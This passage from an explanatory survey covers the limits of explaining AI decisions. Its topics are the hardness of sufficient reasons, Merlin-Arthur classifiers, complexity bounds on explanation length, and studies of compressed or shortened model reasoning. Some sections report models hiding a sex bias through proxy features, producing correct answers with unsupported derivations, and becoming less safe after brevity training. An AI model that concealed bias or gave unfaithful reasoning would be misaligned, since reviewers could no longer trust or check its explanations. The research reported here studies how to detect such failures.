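Bassan and colleagues also found that the search becomes easy if the explanation only has to work on average across a fixed dataset of files. The same set of features then applies to every applicant, and a fast algorithm finds a subset-minimal set for any model that runs quickly. But the average can be 95% even when the set explains almost nothing about the decision under review. The next section discusses the length of explanations for whole models.

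### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Another way around the hardness is to design a model so that its explanations can be tested. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) splits the work among three programs. *Arthur* classifies an input from only a small part of it, and may answer "don't know". *Merlin* sees the whole input and selects the part that Arthur receives, aiming for the correct answer. *Morgana* also selects a part, but aims for the wrong answer. Arthur has no information about which of them selected the part it receives.

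Morgana's role is to prevent Merlin and Arthur from using a private code. Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and both kinds show sea and sky equally often. Merlin could select a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would then always answer correctly, although the patches are useless as explanations. Morgana can exploit this code by selecting the sky from a picture of a boat, which leads Arthur to answer "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to answer "don't know" when shown sea or sky, so Merlin has to select something that distinguishes the two classes.

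The guarantee concerns *average precision*. Pick a random input, take the part that Merlin selects, and then pick another random input that contains the same part. Average precision is the probability that both inputs belong to the same class. Two measured error rates bound it:

- ε_c, the completeness error: in each class, Arthur answers correctly on Merlin's selection with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
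- ε_s, the soundness error: in each class, Morgana's selection leads Arthur to the wrong class with probability at most ε_s.

The theorem states that

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

*B* is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The *relative success rate* α compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on inputs that contain one of Merlin's successful selections, so a weak adversary gives a low α. The *asymmetric feature correlation* κ measures how strongly features that are spread over many inputs in one class are concentrated in a few inputs in the other.

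With ε_c = 5%, ε_s = 2% and the other three quantities equal to 1, average precision is at least 93%. For two equally common classes, the selected part then carries at least 0.63 of the one bit needed to identify the class. Raising κ to 10 lowers the bound to 78%, and raising it to 100 lowers the bound to 27%, which is too low to be useful because a coin toss would achieve 50%.

An artificial example from the paper shows why κ matters. One class has six pictures with a single fish each and one picture with six fruits. The other has six pictures with a single fruit each and one with all six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears exactly once in each class, so no single fish or fruit indicates the class. Yet Merlin and Arthur can use "fish" for one class and "fruit" for the other, and the scheme fails on only two of the 14 pictures. Here κ is 6, and precision is 50% despite the low error rates.

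Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and 1/α stay small, but acknowledge that they cannot yet confirm a small κ for a real dataset. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they could compare the bound with measured precision, and the bound was always lower. It was close for larger selections but dropped sharply for very small ones, so the shortest explanations had the weakest guarantee. Ensuring a high α requires an adversary about as powerful as the helper. For tables with few columns, Morgana can try every selection, because there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of 14 features.

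They also tested whether the method exposes a hidden bias. They trained the system on census data to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for selecting "sex" as the explanation. When training ignored soundness, Merlin selected education for men and working hours for women, and the system still discriminated by sex. When training required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin selected "sex" despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin avoid "sex" again, but accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance, and the discrimination stopped. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data for this test. With those columns included, Merlin could use them to signal a person's sex.

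The 93% is an average over all applicants, so it is a weaker guarantee for a reviewer of one loan. By the paper's calculation for single selections, an average of 93% guarantees a precision of 80% or more for only about 65% of decisions. The scheme also requires the bank to replace its model with a new one and to have correct answers for measuring errors. Even then, Merlin reads the whole file before selecting any features, so a feature left out of the explanation can still influence the selection.

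### Reasons that survive later disclosures

A loan file may also change during review, and new information can undermine the reasons given for a decision. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (Li, 2026) considers a bank that approves applicants with stable income and low debt. The bank withdraws the approval if a recent default comes to light, and restores it if the applicant then produces a verified guarantor.

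Li defines a *robust core* as a set of disclosed facts that keeps the decision the same no matter which other facts from a fixed list are also disclosed. In the example, with all four facts on the list, the smallest robust core is stable income, low debt and the guarantor. The guarantor has to be included even if no default has been disclosed yet, because without it a default would overturn the approval. If the list leaves out defaults, stable income and low debt are enough. The guarantee therefore depends on the list, and Li notes that a longer list can make a robust core fragile.

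For the complexity results, Li assumes that a program has already converted the model into an explicit catalogue of the combinations that trigger an approval and those that cancel one. Even with this catalogue, checking a robust core for an approval is coNP-complete, and deciding whether one of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Both tasks are easier for refusals, where checking a core is fast and deciding whether one of a given size exists is NP-complete.

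Li trained decision trees on three standard datasets about credit, income and breast cancer, reduced each to between 6 and 12 yes-or-no features, and computed the smallest robust core for every approval or other positive decision. The median core never had more than four facts, and the largest had five. A *greedy* method, which at each step adds the fact that rules out the most remaining ways to overturn the decision, found a smallest core in at least 98.3% of cases. But in an artificial family based on parity, the smallest core contained half of all the facts.

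A person with a budget of 30 checks can confirm a core of four facts, but not the evidence that the core is robust. For the credit data with 12 features, the catalogue held 1,132 combinations that trigger approval and 1,861 that cancel it, so the person must leave that evidence to a program. The experiments also stop at 12 features because Li's method examines every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each feature added.

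### Proving that an input is unnecessary

Banks may also want to claim that a feature makes no difference, for example that removing the postcode from the application form would not change any decision. As with sufficiency, one counterexample refutes the claim, here two applicants who differ only in postcode and get different decisions. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that ruling out every such pair is coNP-complete for a model given as a compact circuit, even when the claim concerns just one feature and there are only two possible actions. The proof uses the same device as the loan formula above, adding an input that makes a difference only if some logical formula can be false.

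An experiment with a digit classifier shows that a test on sample data can mislead. Simas divided each image into 16 blocks with four brightness levels each and trained a decision tree to recognise the digit. On 510 distinct test images, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce all of the tree's predictions, but 15 were needed to reproduce them on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas produced two images that differ only in that block and get different predictions. Some of these images look nothing like handwriting, so 11 blocks might be enough in practice, but confirming that would require defining exactly which images can occur and doing another audit.

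The audit of all 4.3 billion images was possible because the model was a tree. Each of its 121 endpoints covers a region of images that get the same prediction, so a program only had to compare the pairs of regions with different predictions, of which there are at most 7,260. Simas recommends keeping such structure when building a system, so that an auditor doesn't have to rediscover it. The simplest case is an input the program never reads, which anyone with access to the code can confirm by inspection. A bank can much more easily prove that its model never receives the postcode than that a postcode it does receive makes no difference, although other features may still reveal where the applicant lives.

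## How short a faithful explanation of a whole model can be

A sufficient reason covers one applicant and everyone who shares the named features. A bank's auditors may instead want an explanation of the whole model that lets them work out its decision on any application. Two recent papers argue that for capable models such an explanation must be inaccurate or too long to read. Both measure length in a way that doesn't depend on the writer's skill.

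### The shortest possible description

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function *g*, written K(*g*), is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats a model *f* and its explanation *g* as functions from inputs to outputs, and counts the explanation as readable if K(*g*) is at most some threshold *k*. The choice of programming language matters little. A program in one language can run in another with an added interpreter, so switching languages changes every function's complexity by at most a fixed amount.

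Short descriptions are scarce. There is one program of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on, which makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

programs of *k* bits or fewer. Each computes at most one function, so at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 functions have descriptions that short.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) cites an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, with 4.6 characters to a word. At seven bits per character, a reviewer reads about 77,000 bits in ten minutes. If each application has 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible applications and 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules for approving or refusing them. Only about 2 to the power of 77,000 of those rules, a tiny fraction, can be described in a text that takes ten minutes or less to read.

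For one of these rules picked at random, every explanation of that length would almost certainly be wrong about at least a quarter of the applications. Rao states this result for explanations almost as long as the full table of decisions, but his calculation supports it only up to about 18% of the table's length, or 189,000 bits here. However, nearly all of these rules are patternless tables that no bank would use, while the scorecard can be written in a few lines of code. The counting argument proves that most possible rules have no short description, but not that a particular bank's model is one of them.

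### Errors in a simpler explanation

Under Rao's *complexity gap theorem*, an explanation *g* must differ from the model *f* on at least one input if *g* is simpler than *f*, with K(*g*) smaller than K(*f*) by more than a fixed margin. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, and K(*f*) could not be larger than K(*g*). The shortest explanation with no errors is therefore exactly as long as the shortest program for the model.

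The theorem nearly restates the definition, and it doesn't measure how often the explanation is wrong. Suppose a bank identifies customers by 30-bit numbers, which allows about a billion customers. Its model applies the scorecard to everyone but reverses the result for 1,000 customers picked at random. An exact description has to identify those customers, which will almost certainly take more than 20,000 bits. The scorecard alone is far shorter and gives the wrong result for about one customer number in a million.

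Suzuki and Wang construct a more extreme case for models that choose their outputs at random. They start with a simple model and move a tiny amount of probability from one output to another whose shortest description is extremely long. The changed model must be about as complex as that output, because a program could find the output by comparing the two models and seeing which probability rose. The amount moved can be as small as they like, so a model can be vastly more complex than an almost perfectly accurate explanation of it.

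An auditor can deal with this by setting a tolerance for error. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) divide the description of a model's behaviour into an explanation and the corrections needed to recover the model from it. They look for the least complex explanation that keeps the error within a limit chosen by the user. In the bank example, the scorecard is the explanation and the list of 1,000 customers is the correction. Leaving out the list matters little to an auditor studying how the bank treats customers in general, but it misleads a reviewer whose applicant is on the list.

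Rao's definitions also compare only inputs and outputs, so the two-step model has the same Kolmogorov complexity whichever step comes first. His theorems therefore don't apply to reliance claims. Gauderis and colleagues are stricter and require an explanation detailed enough to reconstruct what each part of the model does.

### Smooth models and single regions

Rao also asks how long an explanation must be if it may be wrong by up to δ. He considers models with *d* numerical inputs, each scaled between 0 and 1, and one numerical output. When the input values change, the output changes by at most *L* times the distance between the old and new values. A credit score can meet this condition, but an approval decision cannot, because it jumps from "no" to "yes".

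The explanation can then be a table. Divide each input's range into *m* equal intervals, which splits the space of inputs into *mᵈ* cubes, and record the model's output at the centre of each cube. No point in a cube is further than √*d*/(2*m*) from its centre, so the table is wrong by at most *L*√*d*/(2*m*). Rounding *L*√*d*/(2δ) up to a whole number gives an *m* that keeps the error within δ. For a fixed number of inputs, the length of the table in bits grows at most in proportion to

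(*L*/δ)ᵈ log(*L*/δ).

The number of entries is easy to work out for *L* = 1:

| Number of inputs | Entries for an error of 0.1 | Entries for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 225 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 quadrillion |

The length of the explanatory table grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a fixed number of inputs, it grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. But with ten inputs, halving the error makes the table about a thousand times longer.

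A table of this size is always enough, but a much shorter explanation may exist. For example, a weighted sum of 100 inputs is smooth, and its formula fits on a page. Rao gives a lower bound to show that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but the bound is only about *d* log₂(*L*/δ) bits, which is 33 bits for ten inputs and an error of 0.1. He also claims that the bound holds for every smooth function, which cannot be right, because a function that always outputs the same simple number has a short and exact description.

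The counting step does prove exponential growth for the hardest smooth functions. With *L* = 1, dividing each of ten inputs into four intervals gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cubes. In each cube, the output can form a small peak or dip, reaching 0.125 above or below zero. An explanation accurate to 0.1 can't fit both a peak and a dip in the same cube, so each explanation fits at most one pattern. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible patterns, so at least one needs a description of a million bits or more.

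Real data can allow a shorter explanation. Rao shows that the exponent depends on the dimension of the region where inputs occur, so 1,000 inputs that vary together along a 10-dimensional surface count as ten. Even then, a table for ten inputs and an error of 0.1 has more than a trillion entries.

Restricting the explanation to inputs close to one case can shorten it far more. If the model is smooth, a single number gives its output to within δ for every input at most δ/*L* away from that case. For example, if a credit score changes by at most 2 points for each €1,000 of income, "the score is 45, give or take 5" holds for anyone whose file differs from the applicant's only in income, and by no more than €2,500. This explanation is short and accurate, but it gives the applicant no reason for the score.

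Rao's claim that the length grows only with log(*Lr*/δ) for any radius *r* holds for small regions but not in general. For larger regions, his proof describes a program that finds the small subregion containing an input and returns the right output, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store or compute all those outputs. The pattern of peaks and dips also fits into a large region, so it is a counterexample there.

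### Performance against length

Suzuki and Wang bring in the quality of the model. They consider systems such as language models, which assign a probability to each possible output, and prove that

E[−log₂ *Q*(*Y*|*X*)] + E[ℓ(*X*) + 2 log₂(ℓ(*X*) + 1)] ≥ E[*C*(*Y*|*X*)] + *c*.

E stands for an average over the environment, meaning the inputs *X* that the system receives and the correct outputs *Y*. The other quantities are:

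- −log₂ *Q*(*Y*|*X*), the *log-perplexity*, measures performance. *Q*(*Y*|*X*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output. The log-perplexity is 0 if the model is certain of that output and 10 bits if it gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024.
- ℓ(*X*) is the length in bits of a *completely faithful* explanation of what the model does with input *X*. From such an explanation, a fixed interpretation program can calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone asks.
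- *C*(*Y*|*X*), the *conditional complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output when given the input.
- *c* is a constant (in practice negative) that is the same for every model and input, but depends on the interpretation program.

The proof turns an explanation into a program. Someone who has the explanation knows the probability of every output, so they can use a standard code that gives likely outputs short codewords. The codeword for *Y* is about −log₂ *Q*(*Y*|*X*) bits long. The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces *Y* from *X*, so their total length is at least *C*(*Y*|*X*). The term with 2 log₂ covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

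Suppose the correct outputs have an average conditional complexity of 10,000 bits, and ignore the constant. If the explanation is 2,000 bits long, the log-perplexity must average at least 7,978 bits, so the model assigns the correct output almost no probability. Reducing the log-perplexity to 100 bits requires an explanation of nearly 9,900 bits.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that a model that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both completely faithful and readable by people. They use shortness as a stand-in for readability, since nobody can read a sufficiently long explanation, whatever it contains. For example, a model's weights and code are a completely faithful explanation, but reading them would take four years at 24 hours a day for a model with a billion 16-bit parameters. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications and explaining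 only the parts of the behaviour that matter. An organisation that accepts weaker performance can instead use a simple model and explain it completely.

The inequality gives a weaker bound for loan decisions than for long texts. When the output is "approve" or "refuse", a tiny program can print the correct answer, so *C*(*Y*|*X*) is never more than a small constant and the inequality sets no useful minimum length. One could apply it to the whole model by treating thousands of files as a single input and the list of correct decisions as the output. But that list is complex only if no short rule produces it from the files, and a written lending policy is a short rule that does.

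Randomness in the environment doesn't make an explanation longer either. A sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses usually has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but the best possible model also has a log-perplexity of 1,000 bits, and "each toss is fair" explains that model completely. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the inequality implies nothing about length in such cases. The inequality requires a long explanation only when the model predicts outputs much better than their complexity would suggest, as when it has memorized a long random code.

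The constant also matters for human readers because it includes the length of the interpretation program, and a program that encodes an expert's background knowledge might be longer than any of the explanations. Gauderis and colleagues note that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's prior knowledge, goals and abilities.

Even where the inequality requires a long explanation, it applies only to completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave explanations with some permitted error to future work. Someone reviewing a single refusal seldom needs every output probability, and one failed condition may be enough to settle the case.

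### Short to state, slow to check

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A program that plays chess perfectly by trying every continuation to the end of the game fits on a few pages, but no computer could finish choosing its first move. The program is a short and completely faithful explanation of a perfect player, yet a reader could not use it to confirm that a particular move is best. Suzuki and Wang list running time among the limitations of their result.

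A long explanation can also be quick to use. The bank's list of 1,000 exceptions takes far more bits than the scorecard, but if it is sorted by customer number, a reviewer can check whether an applicant is on it with about ten comparisons, halving the remaining list each time. At 20 seconds each, ten comparisons take 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The time to check one decision depends on how much of the explanation the reviewer must use and how much calculation it takes.

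A longer wording can be easier to follow than a shorter one. Participants in the alien-meal experiments were faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time than when the rules defined a concept once and reused its name, which is a standard way to shorten a program.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, is interested in explanations that programs can find and check. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* starts from the hope that an explanation of a behaviour needs no more parameters than the model itself. For GPT-3, an explanation of why the words "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together could then take up to 175 billion parameters. An explanation that long would be far too large for a person to understand, but a computer might be able to search for it while training the model.

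In the same post, ARC then rejects the hope as "not quite" plausible. Its counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to describe, but a regularity in the results might come from a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC therefore suggests limiting the computation used in the search instead. A pattern has to turn up often to cause a noticeable regularity, so a computer may be able to find it with no more computation than running the model takes.

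This is consistent with Rao, whose explanations reproduce what a model does and never need to be longer than the model's shortest program. ARC wants to explain why a regularity holds, and that explanation can be longer than the rules that produce the regularity.

### Complexity that nobody can prove

Anyone can prove that a model has low complexity by producing a short program for it, but proving that no short program exists is generally impossible. Gregory Chaitin published the reason in 1974. Suppose a formal proof system that proves only true statements could prove that some string *x* has a complexity above one million bits. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first such proof, and print the string it mentions. If the proof rules and the search take 10,000 bits, the program needs only about 20 more to specify the number one million. The string would then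 have a description of about 10,020 bits, which contradicts the proof.

Every such system therefore has a threshold, and it cannot prove that anything is more complex than that. It also follows that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment. They hypothesize that language tasks are complex, because programs wrote text poorly until large models arrived. Because of these limits, a bank generally can't prove that its model is too complex for a short explanation, and an auditor has no general way to test whether one exists that the bank failed to find.

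In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) applies Chaitin's argument to policy compliance. He combines an input, an output and a policy into one string, and assumes that a substantial share of such strings comply, so that some compliant strings are very complex. He proves that for any fixed formal verifier there is a threshold *n* such that the verifier cannot prove of any particular string that it both complies and has complexity above *n*. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant strings of high complexity.

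The conclusion doesn't follow, because Chaitin's argument already rules out proving the second half of that statement, while the first half may be easy to prove on its own. A loan file might contain a million random digits, but a program can still certify the refusal by comparing the income, missed payments and guarantor with the policy. Verification does have real limits when no program can decide in every case whether a policy holds, as with a requirement that a system never produce a forbidden output however long it runs. Those limits come from the difficulty of the question, not the complexity of the file.

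Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. Under his definition, a verifier can already certify any case that has a valid proof, so attaching proofs would not let it certify more cases. They are still worth asking for because they can save the verifier the work of finding them.

### What a regulator can require

Rao argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. He reasons that an unrestricted model can be more complex than anything a person can understand, so any readable explanation of such a model must contain some error, which stops being negligible as the gap in complexity grows.

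The first step follows from the gap theorem, but the second doesn't. For a model that approves or refuses, Rao's lower bound on the error means only that the explanation gives at least one wrong answer. The scorecard with 1,000 exceptions meets this bound but is wrong about only one customer in a million. If the number of exceptions stays at 1,000 and the customer numbers get longer, the complexity gap grows while the error rate falls. Greater capability doesn't always require greater complexity either, as the short program for perfect chess shows.

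A weaker version of the claim is correct. If a rule sets both a maximum length and a maximum error, some models may have no explanation that meets both limits. Rao recommends that regulators check for this before they impose such a rule, but they would need to know the length of the shortest explanation within the permitted error, and no general method can compute it. Regulators can still confirm that the limits are achievable if someone produces an explanation that meets them.

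The laws Rao discusses do not appear to require the impossible combination. By his account, Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output, while remaining accurate. He also cites financial guidance that requires both interpretable models and accurate credit decisions. But requiring accurate decisions is different from requiring an explanation that predicts every decision. A simple scorecard that performs well could be both interpretable and accurate enough to comply. The right to an explanation in Article 86 doesn't require an account of the whole model either.

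Rao's practical advice doesn't depend on the impossibility claim. He recommends that regulators specify what an explanation is for, which inputs it must cover, how much error they will accept and how long it may be. For the loan applicant, they could require an explanation that is correct about her case and short enough to check. Auditors looking for discrimination need one that covers many applicants, and they could accept a small error rate only if the errors did not fall mainly on one group.

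## When a shortened explanation stops supporting its conclusion

Most explanations that reach a reviewer are summaries. A bank's software might produce four pages of reasoning about one refusal and show the reviewer three lines. Three lines can be enough for one decision, even if a complete account of the model would have to be far longer. The reviewer needs to know whether they can still establish the conclusion from those three lines.

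### The restoration test

The following test is a synthesis, not an established result. It combines the definition of a supporting explanation with the reviewer's budget:

*A shortened explanation still supports its conclusion if the reviewer can restore and check every omitted step within the budget.*

The steps that remain in the text also count against the budget. Any valid steps can fill the gap, even if they differ from the ones the writer cut. When an explanation fails the test, its conclusion may still be true and every sentence in it accurate, but the reviewer would have to take the conclusion on trust.

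Whether a shortened explanation still supports its conclusion depends on the reader, who has to know that something is missing and how to rebuild it. The reader may also need time and tools, such as a calculator or access to bank records. A reader who can ask the model for a missing step has less to rebuild.

### One explanation, two numbers

The claim that 8,629 is prime follows from the explanation "no prime up to its square root divides it". If a number is the product of two smaller ones, the lesser factor is at most the number's square root, and any prime that divides that factor also divides the number.

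The square root of 8,629 is about 92.9, and there are 24 primes below that, from 2 to 89. The explanation leaves out all 24 divisions. A reviewer with a calculator and a list of primes can do them in eight minutes at 20 seconds each, so the explanation supports the claim for a reviewer who can make up to 30 checks.

The number 1,000,003 is also prime, and the same explanation is true of it. But its square root is just over 1,000, and dividing by all 168 primes up to that would take 56 minutes. A reviewer who stopped after 30 divisions would have ruled out only the primes up to 113. The number 1,005,973, which is 997 × 1,009, would pass the same 30 divisions, so for this reviewer the explanation doesn't support the claim that 1,000,003 is prime.

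Both results depend on the reviewer's tools. Without a list of primes, a reviewer might divide 8,629 by 2 and then by every odd number up to 91. That takes 46 divisions, so the explanation would fail even for the smaller number. With a computer, a short program can do all 168 divisions for the larger number almost instantly, and the explanation passes if the reviewer has good reason to trust the program.

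A different explanation can also bring the larger number within the budget. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. It uses a theorem that *n* is prime if there is a number *a* for which both of these conditions hold:

- *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*.
- For every prime *q* that divides *n* − 1, *a* to the power (*n* − 1)/*q* leaves some other remainder.

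Together, the conditions mean that *n* − 1 is the smallest positive exponent for which the power of *a* leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*. So the first *n* − 1 powers of *a* leave *n* − 1 different remainders, and none shares a factor with *n*. The remainders must therefore be all the numbers from 1 to *n* − 1, which means no number between 1 and *n* divides *n*.

For *n* = 1,000,003, the factorisation is *n* − 1 = 2 × 3 × 166,667, and *a* = 2 works:

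| Power of 2 | Why the certificate includes it | Remainder when divided by 1,000,003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,002 | *n* − 1 | 1 |
| 500,001 | (*n* − 1)/2 | 1,000,002 |
| 333,334 | (*n* − 1)/3 | 499,501 |
| 6 | (*n* − 1)/166,667 | 64 |

The certificate must also prove that 166,667 is prime. Here 166,666 = 2 × 167 × 499, and *a* = 2 works again. The reviewer can confirm that 167 is prime with 5 divisions and that 499 is prime with 8. In total, the reviewer multiplies out two factorisations, computes eight powers and does 13 divisions, and these 23 checks take under eight minutes.

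This count assumes software that finds the remainder of a large power in one step. On a pocket calculator, the first power in the table takes 19 squarings, each followed by a division, which would use up most of the budget. The reviewer also has to know the theorem, follow its proof, or trust someone who vouches for it. The certificate therefore reduces the number of checks but requires more theory and harder arithmetic.

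Anyone with suitable software could run the 168 divisions just as easily, so the certificate saves little work for a number this small. For a 100-digit prime, no computer could divide by every prime up to the 50-digit square root, but a program can check a Pratt certificate quickly. Finding the certificate may still be hard, because it requires factorising *n* − 1.

### How a summary loses support

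A summary can leave out a step that takes too much work to rebuild, as with 1,000,003. This can also happen with ordinary records. Suppose the loan applicant is paid weekly, and the full explanation adds up 52 payslips to reach €18,000 a year. If the summary keeps only the total, the reviewer has to open all 52 payslips to check it, which takes over 17 minutes. If the bank attaches an official annual income statement, the reviewer can check the total with one comparison.

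Writers also replace a claim about all cases with examples. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every whole number from 0 to 39. A reviewer who checked the first 30 results would find no exception, but *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Similarly, a list of 20 refused applicants doesn't prove that the model refuses everyone like them.

Summaries often drop exceptions to save words. If a summary of the bank's policy leaves out the guarantor clause, the refusal of an applicant who has a guarantor looks correct. A reviewer who knows the policy can restore the exception with one look at the guarantor form, but one who doesn't has no reason to look, because the shortened rule seems complete.

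Links to source records are also easy to cut. An auditor can confirm "two missed payments, ledger lines 212 and 840" with two checks. If the summary keeps only "two missed payments" and the ledger has 900 lines in no useful order, reading it could take five hours.

Finally, a summary can keep the answer but omit the derivation, as in "Her score is 45, so she is below the threshold of 60." A reviewer with the scorecard's table of points can redo the sum, 100 − 30 − 25, in one check. Without the table, they can confirm only that 45 is less than 60. The omission is hard to notice because the conclusion is still there. Recent experiments have found this kind of loss in language models.

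### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

As a language model processes text, it stores numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in a *KV cache*, which it uses to take earlier text into account. Long reasoning makes this cache very large, so developers compress it, usually by deleting the entries for tokens that seem less important. The written reasoning stays the same length, but the model loses access to parts of it.

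*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) tested whether a model can still justify its answers after this kind of compression. An uncompressed model first wrote out its reasoning for each problem. For each compression method, the researchers gave the model the same problem and reasoning, cut the stored entries for the reasoning to 256 tokens, and had the model write its final response. A second language model judged whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning for it was fully correct.

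The study compared ten methods that delete entries with one, KIVI, that keeps every entry but stores it less precisely. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on AIME competition mathematics and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. "Faulty" is the share of correct answers whose reasoning the judge did not rate as fully correct.

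| Cache | AIME accuracy | AIME faulty | GPQA accuracy | GPQA faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 67.4% | 4.3% | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| KIVI (lower precision) | 67.4% | 4.5% | 58.8% | 55.5% |
| SnapKV (deletes entries) | 50.0% | 65.5% | 56.7% | 76.9% |
| LagKV (deletes entries) | 36.3% | 48.3% | 57.9% | 90.2% |
| StreamingLLM (deletes entries) | 20.0% | 23.5% | 46.8% | 64.2% |

With SnapKV, the model kept about three-quarters of its accuracy on AIME, but roughly two-thirds of its correct answers had faulty reasoning. On GPQA, LagKV left accuracy unchanged, but the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning rose to 90%. That share was already high without compression, partly because a model can guess the right option. KIVI's results were close to the uncompressed model's on AIME, but on GPQA its share of correct answers with faulty reasoning was 13 percentage points higher, although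 Ai and colleagues describe its results as close on every measure.

A more careful comparison used only the AIME problems that the model answered correctly both with and without compression, and for which its uncompressed reasoning was sound. SnapKV made the explanation faulty for 64.8% of these problems, and KIVI for 4.2%. In 94% of the faulty cases under SnapKV, the fault arose because the model reached the right answer and then built an unsupported derivation around it. This was the cause in 58% of the faulty cases without compression, which were much rarer.

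Accuracy was a poor guide for choosing a method. On the 2026 AIME problems, the rank correlation between a method's accuracy and the quality of its reasoning was −0.95, so the most accurate methods tended to have the worst reasoning. Enlarging the cache from 512 to 8,192 tokens improved accuracy, but the reasoning on AIME stayed worse than the uncompressed model's at every size.

Accuracy was more informative on RULER, where the model has to find facts in a very long text. The deletion methods lowered accuracy from 79% to between 28% and 61%. RULER's questions depend on exact passages, and without them the model usually answers incorrectly.

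The main experiment probably exaggerates what would happen in normal use. The model finished reasoning before compression began, so a method could keep the entries near the end, where the answer usually appears, and delete the derivation. In normal use, compression happens while the model is still reasoning. When Ai and colleagues tried this on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 26.7% with SnapKV, and none of the remaining correct answers had faulty reasoning. That result rests on only eight correct answers. They write that the pattern still exists in this setting, but it does not appear in the results for their strongest methods.

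A person checked the automated judge on 400 outputs and agreed with it 94.6% of the time. A second person labelled 50 of these outputs and agreed with the first person on 96% of them. This is good evidence that the judge can recognise faulty reasoning, but both people were assessing the judge's labels. The study did not measure how well a reader with limited time would notice the faults.

### Shortened reasoning as training material

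Developers also shorten the text itself. In *distillation*, they train a small model, the student, to imitate the output of a larger one, the teacher, and shorter text reduces the computation this takes. For *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 pieces of correct reasoning from each of two teachers. They then had two other models rewrite the reasoning, giving them the correct answers and telling them to keep the essential steps. The rewrites averaged between 9% and 21% of the original length.

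Students trained on the full reasoning scored highest in every comparison, though often by only a few points. With one teacher, a nine-billion-parameter student reached 86.6% accuracy after training on the full reasoning, compared with 83.4% and 81.7% after training on the two sets of rewrites.

Griot and colleagues also tested a cruder way to shorten the text, cutting off each original at the length of the shorter rewrite but keeping the final answer. The student therefore saw the start of a derivation followed by its result. With a less resource-intensive training method, the same student scored 82.6% overall, about as well as with the rewrites, but 61% in mathematics, compared with about 90% for the rewrites. Two texts of the same length can thus preserve very different amounts of the derivation, and an overall score can fail to show the difference.

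A student's score measures how useful a text is for training, so the researchers checked separately whether the rewrites were faithful to the original reasoning. They gave a language model the question, the correct answer, the original reasoning and the rewrite. It rated about 98% of more than 283,000 rewrites from each of the two rewriting models as faithful. The lowest rates, 90% to 93%, were on the difficult GPQA questions.

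Besides rating faithfulness, the judge recorded whether each rewrite, read on its own, would support the correct answer. The two ratings were similar for most sets of questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the judge rated 99.7% of one model's rewrites as faithful but found that only 85.8% supported the answer. Griot and colleagues do not explain the gap. Some rewrites may have left out a final step, or the judge may have made mistakes. The gap is consistent with faithfulness and support being separate properties, since a summary can avoid contradicting the original and still omit something the conclusion depends on.

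These ratings are weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. The judge knew the correct answer, which makes it easier to overlook a gap in the argument, and the study reports no comparison with human ratings.

Training a model to reason more briefly can also change its other behavior. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after such training on safety, on accuracy across 29 languages, and on whether they admit that a passage doesn't contain the answer to a question. One version of L1, a method that trains models to control the length of their reasoning, lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8%, but slightly raised its rate of admitting that the answer was missing, from 75.8% to 79.0%. On a smaller model, L1 lowered the rate of admitting a missing answer from 51.0% to 34.6%.

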